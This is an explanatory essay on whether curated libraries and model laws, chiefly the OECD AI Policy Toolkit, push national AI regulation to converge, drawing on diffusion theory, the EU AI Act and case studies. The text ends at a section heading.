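# Do curated libraries of foreign policy examples cause AI regulation to converge?

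## The question and the terms it needs

A curated library of policy examples is a collection of laws, strategies and guidelines from many governments that an organisation selects and labels for officials to consult. Such libraries now exist for artificial intelligence. Officials can also draw on model laws, which are complete legal texts that legislatures can adopt whole or adapt, and templates, which are ready-made wording with blanks to fill in or options to choose from. All of these save officials time. They may also make different countries' AI rules more alike and carry rules from rich countries into places with different markets and weaker regulators. Political scientists have studied since the 1960s why countries end up with similar policies, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

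In June 2026 the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries) released such a library, the AI Policy Toolkit. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* includes a use case in which a digital ministry in an emerging economy has to update its national AI strategy. The ministry fills in a questionnaire and learns in one session that the country has a strategy and a national AI body, but no formal oversight mechanism and no AI training for civil servants. It then retrieves examples of such mechanisms and training from countries in the same United Nations regional group. According to the launch post on the OECD's website, the search yields "options a policymaker can use the same day".

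The OECD made this ministry up, but the shortage of staff is real. Even in South Korea, a rich country, a single official in the science ministry was writing the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act in 2025, with a lawyer's help, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former civil servants in Bangladesh, expect that country's planned data authority to open with about a dozen officials, most of them without any background in machine learning. Officials with so little help or expertise have good reason to borrow from foreign examples.

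Curated libraries make laws converge only if three claims are true, and each can hold while the next fails. The first is that libraries change what officials read, though they may only give faster access to a European text that every drafter would have read anyway. The second is that what officials read changes the law, which is doubtful wherever a minister has settled the content beforehand or parliament rewrites the draft. The third is that many such changes, added up over many countries, make laws more alike. If one country's drafters borrow from Singapore and another's from Spain, both have learned from abroad, but their laws may end up further apart than before. The OECD toolkit puts examples from the user's own region first, so it could make laws more alike within each region but less alike between regions.

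### Diffusion, transfer, transplant and convergence

Policy diffusion occurs when some governments' choices influence those of others. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, found two uses of the term "diffusion". Some scholars use it for any such spread, including by treaty or under pressure, while others limit it to voluntary adoption. The wider sense suits AI law better, because nobody can say in advance how voluntary a given adoption was. Diffusion researchers study the pattern of adoption across many countries, which often follows an S-shaped curve in which a few countries adopt early, many follow quickly, and the rest adopt slowly.

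Policy transfer is officials' deliberate use of policies or institutions from another place. Scholars of transfer study single cases to find out who took what from where. The team with the toolkit engages in transfer even if no other country does the same. Lawyers call a rule moved from one legal system into another a legal transplant, a term the legal historian Alan Watson popularized in the 1970s. A transplant can copy a rule word for word and still work differently, because different courts interpret it and different laws surround it.

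Convergence means that policies become more alike over time. It is an outcome, while the other three terms describe processes that can lead to it. Transfer can happen without convergence, because a government may change a borrowed law beyond recognition or study a foreign law in order to avoid it. Knill points out that countries can also arrive at similar policies through separate events at home, without influencing each other.

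### Three measures of convergence

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, distinguish the degree, direction and scope of convergence, all of which a researcher can measure. The degree is the fall in variation between countries from one date to a later one. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, σ = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n), where xᵢ is the strictness of country i's rules, x̄ is the average strictness and n is the number of countries. Policies have converged if σ is smaller at the later date. The direction is the movement of the average towards stricter or laxer rules. The scope is the number of countries and policies that a given cause of convergence affects, out of all those under study.

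Five invented countries, with rules scored from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), show why one measure is not enough.

| Situation | Scores | Average | σ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | |
| Lax countries catch up | 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | Convergence towards stricter rules |
| Strict countries loosen | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Convergence towards laxer rules |
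| All tighten equally | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.0 | 2.8 | Common movement, no convergence |
| Two copy a very strict law | 0, 2, 10, 10, 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | The two converge, the group diverges |

The last row matters most for libraries. In it, two countries copy the same text and become identical to each other, but variation in the whole group goes up. Holzinger and Knill separate degree from scope because of this case. Knill also lists each country's distance from an exemplary model, a measure that is easy to confuse with σ. A study that scores national bills by their closeness to the European AI Act uses this distance measure, so its result may differ from a finding about variation among the countries.

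Direction makes sense only for policies that come in degrees, such as the size of a fine. It is hard to say whether a licence requirement is stricter than liability for damage, and AI laws differ a good deal in their choice of such instruments.

Countries can also agree on goals but choose different instruments. Two governments may both promise trustworthy AI, while one requires an assessment before a product goes on sale and the other publishes voluntary guidance. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national AI strategies. Support for AI research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, but the strategies kept diverging on human-rights goals, public participation in governance, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. A promise in a strategy commits a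 government to little, so agreement in strategies is weak evidence of agreement in law.

### From exposure to enforcement

A foreign example must pass through five stages before it changes anything for a company or a citizen, and convergence can stop at any of them. An official must first come across the example (exposure), then study it closely enough to take something from it (reading), then put some of it into a text (drafting). A cabinet or legislature must adopt the text (enactment), and a body with staff and money must apply it (enforcement).

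The later links look weaker than the earlier ones. In 14 interview sessions for the toolkit, officials told the OECD that turning a strategy into action was harder than drafting one. Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but according to Chowdhury and Das, the cabinet approved it only in February 2026. The planned Responsible AI Office does not exist yet. Rwanda estimated that its policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million by 2023. Bangladesh's policy of early 2026 provides for seven regulatory bodies and mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems, but the country's main government databases cannot exchange data. Development scholars call this isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a working institution without its capacity to function. Chowdhury and Das chose their cases to make a point, so the cases do not show how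 common the problem is. They also note that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

Holzinger and Knill deliberately leave enforcement out of their analysis because adopting a programme is "a poor predictor of its implementation". The choice is reasonable, but it means that a finding of convergence holds only up to the fourth link. Two countries with nearly the same statute may still differ completely in practice.

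### Other reasons why laws look alike

Suppose that laws do become more alike after libraries appear. At least five other causes could have produced the same result.

One rival explanation for convergence is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad because firms and governments want access to the European market. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms. In the de facto form, firms apply the EU standard everywhere because separate versions cost more. In the de jure form, other governments write the standard into their own law. The effect depends on the size of the EU market, the EU's ability and will to set strict rules, and firms being unable to easily take their business elsewhere or make a separate product for Europe. Data protection fits well: Apple and Google applied the EU's rules worldwide, and the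 rules inspired a California law of 2018 and a Brazilian one of 2020. Crum traces the de jure form partly to the EU's reputation, which leads other governments to use its laws as a template. Because this is close to what a library does, only the pull of the market is a true rival to the library explanation.

Donors may also cause regulation to converge. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked on their policies with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and with UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that in African countries that have not published a full framework, early work often depends on donor partnerships or university-led consultations. The influence of donors is hard to separate from that of libraries, because France's development agency and the Inter-American Development Bank supported the OECD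 toolkit, and the OECD counts development agencies among the toolkit's main users. An example from the library may therefore reach a ministry through a donor's adviser.

Firms lobby many governments at once and may ask each for the same thing. Chowdhury and Das cite Nigeria, where a Google report recommending a cloud-first approach guided the 2025 AI strategy, and Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy.

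Governments may also converge because they face the same problem. Deepfakes and automated hiring reached many countries within a few years, and ministries could well have chosen similar remedies without looking at each other's policies. Holzinger and Knill call this independent problem-solving.

The last cause is a shared vocabulary. Words such as transparency, accountability and trustworthy AI have been in common use since the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019. Two texts full of these words will look related to a reader or a computer program even if the legal duties they impose have little in common.

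Similarity between policies cannot show which of these causes produced it, because any of them could. Costa Rica's strategy of October 2024, for example, drew on the EU AI Act, the American risk-management framework, the policies of Latin American neighbours, and OECD and UNESCO recommendations, according to Marlon Avalos of the science ministry in the forum transcript *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (Digital Watch, 2025). A researcher who found European phrases in the strategy could not tell from the text how they got there. The toolkit played no part, since Costa Rica proposed it afterwards because the drafting had been so hard. Anyone who later attributes toolkit users' European-looking policies to the toolkit may therefore have cause and effect reversed.

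Dates, copied mistakes and experiments can give better evidence of influence than resemblance between laws. Dates help because a cause comes before its effect. If the law of a country outside Europe refers to a European directive, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the text could have come from a donor, a consultant or a database. An experiment that shows a foreign example to some officials and not to others can isolate the example's first effects, but it ends long before a law would pass.

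### The two European laws and frontier AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to handle personal data, and must report serious breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. People can see and correct their data, in some cases have it deleted, and contest important decisions made about them entirely by machine. Independent authorities in each member state enforce the law, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover. The GDPR also binds foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. Personal data can flow freely from the EU only to countries whose data protection the European Commission, the EU's executive, has judged adequate. Transfers to other countries need safeguards, typically special contract clauses, which gives foreign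 governments a direct reason to write similar laws.

The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, are legal if providers manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and pass an assessment before sale. Lower-risk systems have only transparency duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whose providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The rules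 on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the technical standards were late. Any government that copied the 2024 text therefore copied the old dates.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The closest term in the AI Act is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also uses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations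 (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models as well. According to the Commission's summary, providers of these models must notify the Commission of them, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attack. Any legislature can copy a threshold in one line, but a fixed number becomes outdated quickly because developers use more computation every year, so it covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

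## What the libraries and model laws contain and how examples are chosen

Officials can borrow from a library only the policies that it contains and that its search function shows them. For AI policy, the main library is the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a public database that the OECD (2025) calls the most comprehensive of its kind. The AI Policy Toolkit of June 2026 adds a questionnaire and a search engine. The OECD has published the questions and most of the selection rules, so it is possible to trace how one country's policy is chosen and shown to officials in another.

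### Who fills the Navigator

The collection grew from 814 entries in August 2022 to more than 1,300 when the OECD relaunched it as the Navigator. By June 2026 it had 2,297 entries, along with 1,091 policy documents, from more than 80 jurisdictions. The toolkit also searches 1,808 OECD reports and 58 posts from the OECD's AI blog.

Entries come from OECD analysts and from national contact points, the officials who report on their governments' policies. The contact points decide what to list. New submissions appear online at once, and the contact points check the data twice a year.

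Nobody in this process checks whether a policy worked, and the OECD states in the documentation for its *AI Policy Toolkit* that it does not vet submissions for effectiveness. On the toolkit's FAQ page, however, it calls the same collection "vetted by OECD analysts and our government contact points", while in its terms of use it disclaims any independent check of accuracy or completeness. These statements are compatible if vetting means confirming that an entry belongs in an AI policy database, but an official who reads only the FAQ page could easily take "vetted" to mean more than that.

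In 2022, Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of trade and data governance at George Washington University, compared the entries with national websites. *Building Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2023) reports that some links did not work, some information was out of date, and she could find no evidence of some activities, such as public consultations. An earlier version of the study, *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2022), sorts the entries by type. Of the 780 that remained after she removed blanks and duplicates, the largest groups were strategies (174) and funding programmes (134). Only 56, about 7%, were laws or regulations, so at that time the library could have helped a ministry drafting a strategy much more than a parliament drafting a statute.

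The same study names the 61 countries, besides the EU, that had reported by then. By the World Bank's 2022 income groups, 42 were high-income, 13 were upper-middle-income, six were lower-middle-income (Egypt, India, Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia and Vietnam), and none were low-income. The ten most active reporters supplied 365 of the 780 entries, or 47%, and all of those ten except Turkey and Colombia were high-income. The Navigator now covers more jurisdictions, but the OECD still warns that relevant examples from lower-income and non-OECD countries may be scarce. Rich governments have adopted and reported more policies, so a search that ignored geography would return mostly theirs.

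### The questionnaire

An official who does not yet know what to look for starts with the questionnaire. Its worksheet version (OECD, 2026) lists 85 policy priorities in six groups, called pillars.

| Pillar | Priorities | A typical question, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and institutions | 21 | Does a public body have a mandate to coordinate AI policy? |
| Research, investment, and commercialisation | 13 | Do tax incentives cover AI research? |
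| Energy, connectivity, and compute | 10 | Can researchers and small firms get access to AI chips? |
| Data governance | 13 | Can ministries share data with each other in practice? |
| Adoption and use | 10 | Is there a public register of government AI systems? |
| Human capital and education | 18 | Do primary schools teach AI concepts? |

For each priority, the official ticks "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes / Implemented". The software lists anything missing or incomplete as a gap, highlights the gaps it treats as most significant, and links them to examples. Completing one pillar takes 15 to 30 minutes.

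The OECD says its toolkit is not prescriptive. The toolkit does not score countries, recommend particular laws or draft text, and officials can edit their results. On its FAQ page, the OECD adds that a missing policy may reflect a different context and does not mean that a country is behind. This is true of the examples but less true of the questionnaire, which lists 85 measures and counts every "No" as a gap, implying a view of what a complete AI policy contains. A government that has considered and rejected tax breaks for AI research is still shown as having a gap. On the same FAQ page, the OECD promises a profile of what a government has in place, "what is missing, and what to do next".

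If many ministries work through this list, their agendas may become more alike even if they never copy a foreign text. The effect on regulation would probably be modest, because only about a dozen of the 85 priorities concern rules or guidance for private firms. Most of the rest concern money, training, data and the organisation of government.

The official may not see all the questions. A country without access to suitable AI chips, for instance, is not asked about access to supercomputers, because officials at workshops in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East and North Africa asked the OECD not to give them measures that assume capacity they lack. More important for convergence, the OECD leaves a priority out of the first version of the questionnaire when the collection contains no relevant material on it.

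The questionnaire omits priorities that have no examples for a practical reason, since an official who clicked on one would find an empty page. The OECD also collected extra examples before the release so that each policy option would have some from several regions, and it says that it publishes the list of omitted priorities to guide further collection. Even so, the questionnaire can reveal a gap only after some government has tried to fill it and somebody has recorded the result. Since most of the reporting has come from rich countries, their past choices strongly influence which gaps a poorer country can find in its own policies.

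### How an example reaches the screen

Software starts the search before any official logs on. It splits each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the passages closest to a short, neutrally worded description of each priority, which the OECD maintains. The OECD deliberately keeps the cut-off loose at this stage and does not publish it. Up to 50 candidate passages per priority and region go forward.

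Three AI models then judge whether each candidate document substantively addresses the priority, using the priority's description, the best-matching passages and the document's labels. According to the documentation, a document passes if at least two models answer yes and the confidence is 0.70 or more. It goes to an OECD analyst if one or two answer yes and the confidence is between 0.30 and 0.70, and it drops out if none does. The OECD does not explain how it computes confidence. If confidence is the share of yes votes, two out of three gives 0.67, so only documents with unanimous yes votes pass without a human check.

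All three judges are OpenAI models, so they may well make the same mistakes. One of them, gpt-4o-mini, also assigns the topic labels that the judges receive as part of their evidence. The OECD acknowledges that it has not yet calibrated the judges against a fixed set of human-labelled documents. It records every case in which an analyst overrules the judges' majority and plans to use these cases for calibration.

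Analysts can approve a flagged document, replace it with a better one or remove it. Their choices matter a good deal because the user sees at most three examples per priority in the regional view and at most ten in the global view. The software ranks the remaining documents first by relevance band. Within a band, it puts documents from the user's own UN regional group (one of five) first, then newer documents, and then favours a variety of countries and initiatives. Similarity to the description breaks any ties.

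The official then picks one document and can ask an AI model questions about it. The model answers from that document alone and shows the relevant pages beside its answer. Most officials the OECD interviewed preferred this to a summary of many documents. The choice may also affect convergence, because a combined summary would give every ministry roughly the same average of world practice, while single documents preserve the differences between countries but make it easier to copy one of them closely.

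### A query from Togo

Togo, for example, was still preparing its AI strategy in spring 2026, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026), which draws on a workshop in Nairobi. Its digital ministry might answer "No" to the question about AI risk management frameworks and open the examples. The interface is in English, although Togo's official language is French.

African countries form one UN regional group of 54 members. The report on Africa mentions Egypt's National AI Governance Framework, Rwanda's AI ethics guidelines and South Africa's 2024 policy framework, which a search might plausibly find. This example assumes that the collection contains all three, along with twelve strong documents from other regions. The votes below are invented.

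| Candidate | Yes votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's governance framework | 3 of 3 | Passes |
| Rwanda's ethics guidelines | 1 of 3 | An analyst reviews and approves it |
| South Africa's policy framework | 0 of 3 | Drops out |
| Twelve documents from other regions | 3 of 3 each | Pass |

The regional view shows Egypt and then Rwanda. It can show up to three examples, but the system leaves the third place empty rather than fill it with weaker material. In the global view, Egypt also comes first, ahead of twelve equally relevant documents, because it belongs to the user's region. If an approved document stays in the lower relevance band, Rwanda ranks fourteenth and misses the list of ten, and documents from other regions fill the remaining nine places.

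So the regional rule does counter the dominance of rich countries. Without it, Togo's officials would probably have begun with a document from Europe or North America. Governments had also asked for this. In a planning note for the toolkit, the OECD cited demand for guidance "tailored to local contexts and cultures".

The rule works least well in regions that have published the least. If Egypt had reported nothing and the analyst had rejected Rwanda, no African document would have passed, and the system would have fallen back on the global pool. Because of the limit of three, governments in the group of 54 that report the same gap also see the same few documents first. A government that reports early and diligently could therefore become the model for a whole region without anyone having judged its policy to be good.

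The search returns measures that governments have taken, so it can't show decisions not to act, which can be sensible. The OECD's report on Africa advises governments to look for relevant provisions in their existing data protection, consumer and sectoral laws before they draft AI legislation, and adds that enforcing those laws better may do more good than creating new institutions. A ministry that followed this advice would have little to submit to the Navigator, so other ministries would be unlikely to find its example there.

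### Frontier AI in the questionnaire

No pillar deals with the risks of the most capable AI systems. Three priorities in the governance pillar are related: safeguards for agentic AI (systems that take actions with greater autonomy), the reporting of AI incidents, and ways to identify AI systems that threaten national security. None of the 85 priorities concerns compute thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities or duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The compute pillar is about how a country can obtain more computing power, and an official who completed the questionnaire would not learn from it that some governments use computing power to decide which models to regulate.

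The omission of frontier AI reflects what users asked for. Interviewees in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East and North Africa wanted guidance for sectors such as health, agriculture and education, and the OECD plans a seventh pillar on these. According to the report on Africa, farming applications depend mainly on good data, trusted channels and affordable prices, and do not primarily need frontier models. In the launch post on the OECD's website, however, a contributor writing from the perspective of Costa Rica, one of the supporting governments, names the risks of advanced AI among the challenges that require international cooperation. Still, if rules for frontier AI converge, the toolkit in its present form is unlikely to be the reason.

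### Examples without results

Aaronson mainly asked whether governments evaluate the AI programmes they list. They had marked 48 of the 780 usable entries as evaluated, but she found four evaluations, equal to 0.49% of all 814 entries. Three other entries were labelled "evaluation" but described no method. Of the remaining 41, 27 had no link, eight linked to ordinary reports, three to error pages, two to websites without the evaluation, and one to a Japanese document that she could not translate. She considered the four evaluations useful and credible, though not completely independent, and found no public sign that the OECD had used them to identify good practice.

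The OECD replied that most national AI initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, that it might be too early to evaluate them, and that it encouraged governments to do so. This reasonably explains the lack of evaluations for the strategies, but not for older programmes, such as a Belgian research centre founded in 1984 or an Australian scheme from 1991 that funds research with industry. Governments may also have evaluated programmes without telling the OECD, so the true share evaluated is probably higher. Even so, the library's users could find almost no evaluations. The count is four years old, though, and the collection has almost tripled since.

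An official can still get a lot from an example that reports no results. An incident-reporting scheme from another country shows what counts as an incident, who must report it, how soon and to which authority, and that at least one government managed to adopt such a rule. The toolkit can also point to the organisation responsible, which the official can ask about costs and mistakes. But the text does not show whether firms report anything, or whether the reports have prevented any harm. Political scientists use the term "learning" for adopting a policy because evidence suggests that it works, and the collection rarely contains that evidence.

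Two features of the system make the gap worse. Governments choose what to list, and they have little reason to advertise a programme that failed. The system also ranks recent documents higher, so among equally relevant examples from the same region, the policy with the shortest record comes first. Recent examples can be useful because an old AI policy may address outdated technology, and workshop participants in Asia-Pacific asked for recent ones. Ranking them higher would do less harm if each entry also included a note on results.

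The OECD plans to add implementation factsheets that summarise good practice for each priority. These would move the toolkit from examples towards advice, but whoever writes them would face the same shortage of evaluations. The contributor who wrote the toolkit's launch post expects its success to be measured by "the policies it helps shape", which could include policies that fail in practice.

### Assessments and model laws

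Other organisations offer officials something more directive than a collection of examples.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who pays | How far it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Navigator and Toolkit | Governments and OECD analysts submit entries; OECD staff and software select | The OECD, with support from governments, the EU and development banks | A common checklist, with examples that users may ignore |
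| UNESCO readiness assessment | National experts working with UNESCO | UNESCO and donors | Measures a country against one ethics standard and recommends changes |
| UNCITRAL model laws | Delegates of UN member states | The UN | Complete legal text, which states may adopt or alter |
| Latin American model law on AI | A team from parliaments, UNESCO and universities | Parlatino, which collects dues from its members | Principles and rights; each country designs its own regulator |
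| CIS model law on AI | A state research institute in Belarus | The assembly's member states | Legal text sent to parliaments to put into national law |

UNESCO's readiness assessments are based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021. A national team uses a long questionnaire to examine a country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure, consults interested groups, and writes a report with recommendations. UNESCO publishes the reports on its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, so the observatory is also a library, though it contains more assessments of countries than examples of policies. Dozens of countries have taken part, many in Africa and Latin America.

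The OECD considered a similar structure, with its questionnaire arranged by its own AI principles, but dropped it, partly because governments did not want a tool that measured them against a single international standard. UNESCO's method does measure countries this way, so it should push them harder towards the same principles, but the local team has more room than a search engine to ask whether a measure suits the country.

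About 90 states have based legislation on the 1985 model arbitration law from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law. More than 80 have based legislation on, or at least drawn on, its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The counts include states that changed the text. Adoption on this scale took decades, in fields where firms on both sides of a border benefit from having the same rules. UNCITRAL has no general model law on AI. Its nearest text, the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, covers contracts that software makes or carries out.

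Regional assemblies have moved faster on AI, as several did earlier on data protection. Parlatino, the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, is made up of delegates from national parliaments and cannot make binding law. Its education and science committee decided in September 2023 to write a model law on AI. According to Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* (2024), the nine drafters included two staff members from UNESCO's science office in Montevideo, legislators from Cuba and Uruguay, and academics from Panama and Barcelona.

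Much of the content came from outside the region. The list of rights, which includes a right to disconnect and a right to have a human make the final decision, reproduces a declaration that the University of Deusto in Bilbao issued in 2018. The drafters added material from the European Commission's ethics guidelines and rights of their own choosing, such as compensation for damage and protection from biased algorithms. They also copied the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers agreed in California in 2017 and which call for strict controls on systems that improve or replicate themselves. The Latin American text therefore covers frontier risk more fully than the OECD questionnaire, though only as a principle. The enforcement articles set a few tasks for the authority that applies the law, and let each country choose that authority and decide its other tasks.

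This origin weakens the case for prioritising regional examples in the OECD toolkit. If a Latin American country passed a law based on the model law and reported it to the Navigator, the toolkit would show it to neighbouring ministries as a regional example, but they would be reading Spanish and European Commission wording second-hand.

It is less clear how many legislators read such texts. According to the minutes published as Parlatino's *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024), the assembly's president counted more than 100 model laws in 60 years. That figure covers the laws Parlatino has written, not those parliaments have enacted. At the same meeting, Ana Olivera, who presided over Uruguay's lower house, said the institution needed to make its work better known, even within the member parliaments. At least one other body has used the AI text, since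 a recommendation by Parlasur (2026), the parliament of the Mercosur trade bloc, cites its list of ethical challenges. This shows one advisory body influencing another, which is still several steps away from a national law.

The model law of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics, aims more openly at uniformity. A research institute of Belarus's National Academy of Sciences wrote it, and the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS) adopted it in April 2025, according to the institute's *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (UIIP NAS of Belarus, 2025). The text then went to the member parliaments to put into national legislation. IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) lists the law's aims as common terminology and principles, a common economic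 space, and state support for the introduction of AI. Parliamentarians from eight countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, took part in the meeting that approved the draft.

Some politicians in the region want more than voluntary borrowing. The parliamentary assembly of the CSTO, a military alliance of several of the same states, has included AI in its own programme of model laws for the next five years. Belarus.by reports that the head of the Belarusian delegation said national legislation should reflect every model law the assembly adopts. Even the sponsors are unsure how far this happens. According to the IPA CIS, Andrey Klishas, who chairs the Russian upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, has stressed the need to assess how national legal systems implement the model laws.

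## What theories of copying between governments predict

Whether a library makes laws more alike depends partly on why ministries borrow. An official who wants a rule that has reduced harm elsewhere will choose differently from one who has to satisfy a lender, even if both search the same collection. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, divide the reasons for borrowing into learning, competition, coercion and emulation. They used these four mechanisms to explain why so many countries privatised state companies, opened their financial markets and became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, but the mechanisms can apply to AI rules too. Before attributing similar laws to any of them, researchers have to rule out that governments solved the same problem independently.

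### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

Officials learn when evidence from abroad changes their beliefs about what works. In the strict version of learning, which economists call Bayesian updating, they start with a rough estimate of how well a policy works and revise it with every new observation. When another country adopts the policy, how much they should revise their estimate depends on how that country decided.

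Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks a duty to report AI incidents has a 50% chance of reducing harm. Suppose also that a government adopts such a duty with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.4 if it does not. One foreign adoption then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and raises the official's estimate to 60%. Ten adoptions by governments that each judged for themselves raise the odds to about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), or 98%. But if nine of the ten copied the first, the estimate should stay at 60%.

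A library that lists ten countries with the same rule may not show whether each chose it independently or most copied a few leaders. Simmons and colleagues note that when governments follow a few leaders and disregard their own information, the group tends to get worse results than it could have. A library could reduce this risk by recording where each government got its rule.

Under competition, a government reacts because a rival's policy has changed the economic effects of its own, even if its view of which rule is better stays the same. Countries with similarly strict rules can all stay strict, but once one loosens its rules to attract investment, the others risk losing firms and jobs. They face this risk as long as investors believe the looser rules are better, even if they are not. Treaties that protect foreign investors fit this pattern. According to a summary by Simmons and colleagues,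 Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. They found no evidence that region, common language or colonial history mattered.

A ministry can learn sooner from a library what a rival has done, but the library can't change how easily firms can move. It may even draw attention away from rivals, because the OECD's software ranks examples from the user's own region first, while a country that wants data centres may compete with places on other continents.

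Coercion depends on unequal power. A strong government, or an organisation it influences, changes the incentives until a weaker government adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. Loan conditions are the usual example. Simmons and colleagues also include softer forms, in which a large country acts for its own reasons and leaves others little choice but to follow, as Mexico did when it liberalised after the United States and Canada formed a free-trade area. The Brussels effect is similar, since the EU does not have to ask anyone to copy its laws. Pressure is hard to identify from outside, since some governments accept International Monetary Fund loans so that an outsider will impose reforms they could not otherwise get through at home.

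The softest form of coercion that Simmons and colleagues describe is influence through information and ideas. Calling a library coercive because rich countries pay for it and supply most of its contents would stretch the word, since an official can ignore a search result without penalty. If a donor made its money conditional on closing the gaps that the OECD questionnaire finds, the library would become part of ordinary coercion, even with the same contents.

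Governments emulate when they adopt a policy because others they respect have it, or because it has come to seem normal for a modern state. Between 1950 and 1970, for example, every country expanded mass schooling, whatever its ideology or wealth. Sociologists say emulation spreads mainly through networks of experts who advocate the same solution in many countries, and through peers, often countries that share a language, religion or history. A library can affect emulation by listing a little-known policy beside famous ones under a respected organisation's name. It doesn't determine which countries officials admire, and a minister who wants the country to look like Singapore will probably skip the other entries.

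The categories overlap, as Simmons and colleagues admit. An official who copies a neighbour may be learning from the most relevant case or just following a peer. Lee and Strang, in the same collection of studies, found a mixture in public employment cuts in OECD countries. Governments responded to evidence that cuts had helped the economy but largely disregarded evidence that a bigger public sector had helped growth, because economists had already persuaded them that a smaller one was better. So governments might learn selectively even from a library full of evaluations.

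### The Chilean pension model

The political scientist Kurt Weyland thinks officials often learn badly, and in predictable ways. In 1981 Chile replaced most of its public pension system with compulsory private savings accounts, and in the 1990s several other Latin American countries introduced versions of the scheme. In *Theories of Policy Diffusion*, Weyland (2005) asked why the reforms came in a wave, why they clustered in one region, and why such different countries chose such similar systems. He compared four explanations: pressure from international lenders, the search for legitimacy, rational learning, and mental shortcuts. He concluded that several of them helped explain the reforms, but mental shortcuts gave an especially convincing account.

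He took the shortcuts from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People give too much weight to examples that come easily to mind (availability), and a bold reform next door comes to mind more easily than a cautious one on another continent. They read too much into small samples (representativeness), so a few good early years look like proof that a reform works. They also stay close to their starting point (anchoring), so they change a borrowed model less than their own circumstances require. Together these shortcuts explain the regional cluster, the rapid wave and the similar systems.

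An early plan for Bolivia's reform, written in 1993, has a two-page bibliography that lists twelve reports by Chilean consultants. An account by a member of El Salvador's reform team mentions Chilean consultants many times and no other consultants. One of El Salvador's leading reformers first favoured a mixed public and private system but soon came to support a full reform on Chilean lines. Chile's health and education reforms did not spread in the same way. According to the political scientist Joan Nelson, whom Weyland cites, they were not comprehensive and bold enough to become models.

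A careful official might have behaved in much the same way. *Rational learning and bounded learning in the diffusion of policy innovations* applies a model of rational learning to developing countries' decisions to open up to trade. The choices of neighbours and very successful cases still had the most influence in that model, a pattern that scholars usually attribute to shortcuts. Neighbours often have similar economies, so it makes sense to give their experience extra weight. Even the Bolivian bibliography is ambiguous, because in 1993 hardly anyone outside Chile had experience of running such a system. The Salvadoran reformer's change of mind is stronger evidence of a shortcut, since a mixed system was a known alternative.

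Like the Chilean model, the EU AI Act is early, comprehensive and famous. If Weyland is right, drafters will think of it first whether or not they use a library, and they will keep details that make little sense in their own country. A library could help by making an obscure law as easy to open as a famous one. But it also creates a new kind of availability, because the example listed first becomes the easiest to find. Experiments can test how strongly such displays affect officials.

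### Whether a borrowed rule keeps its meaning

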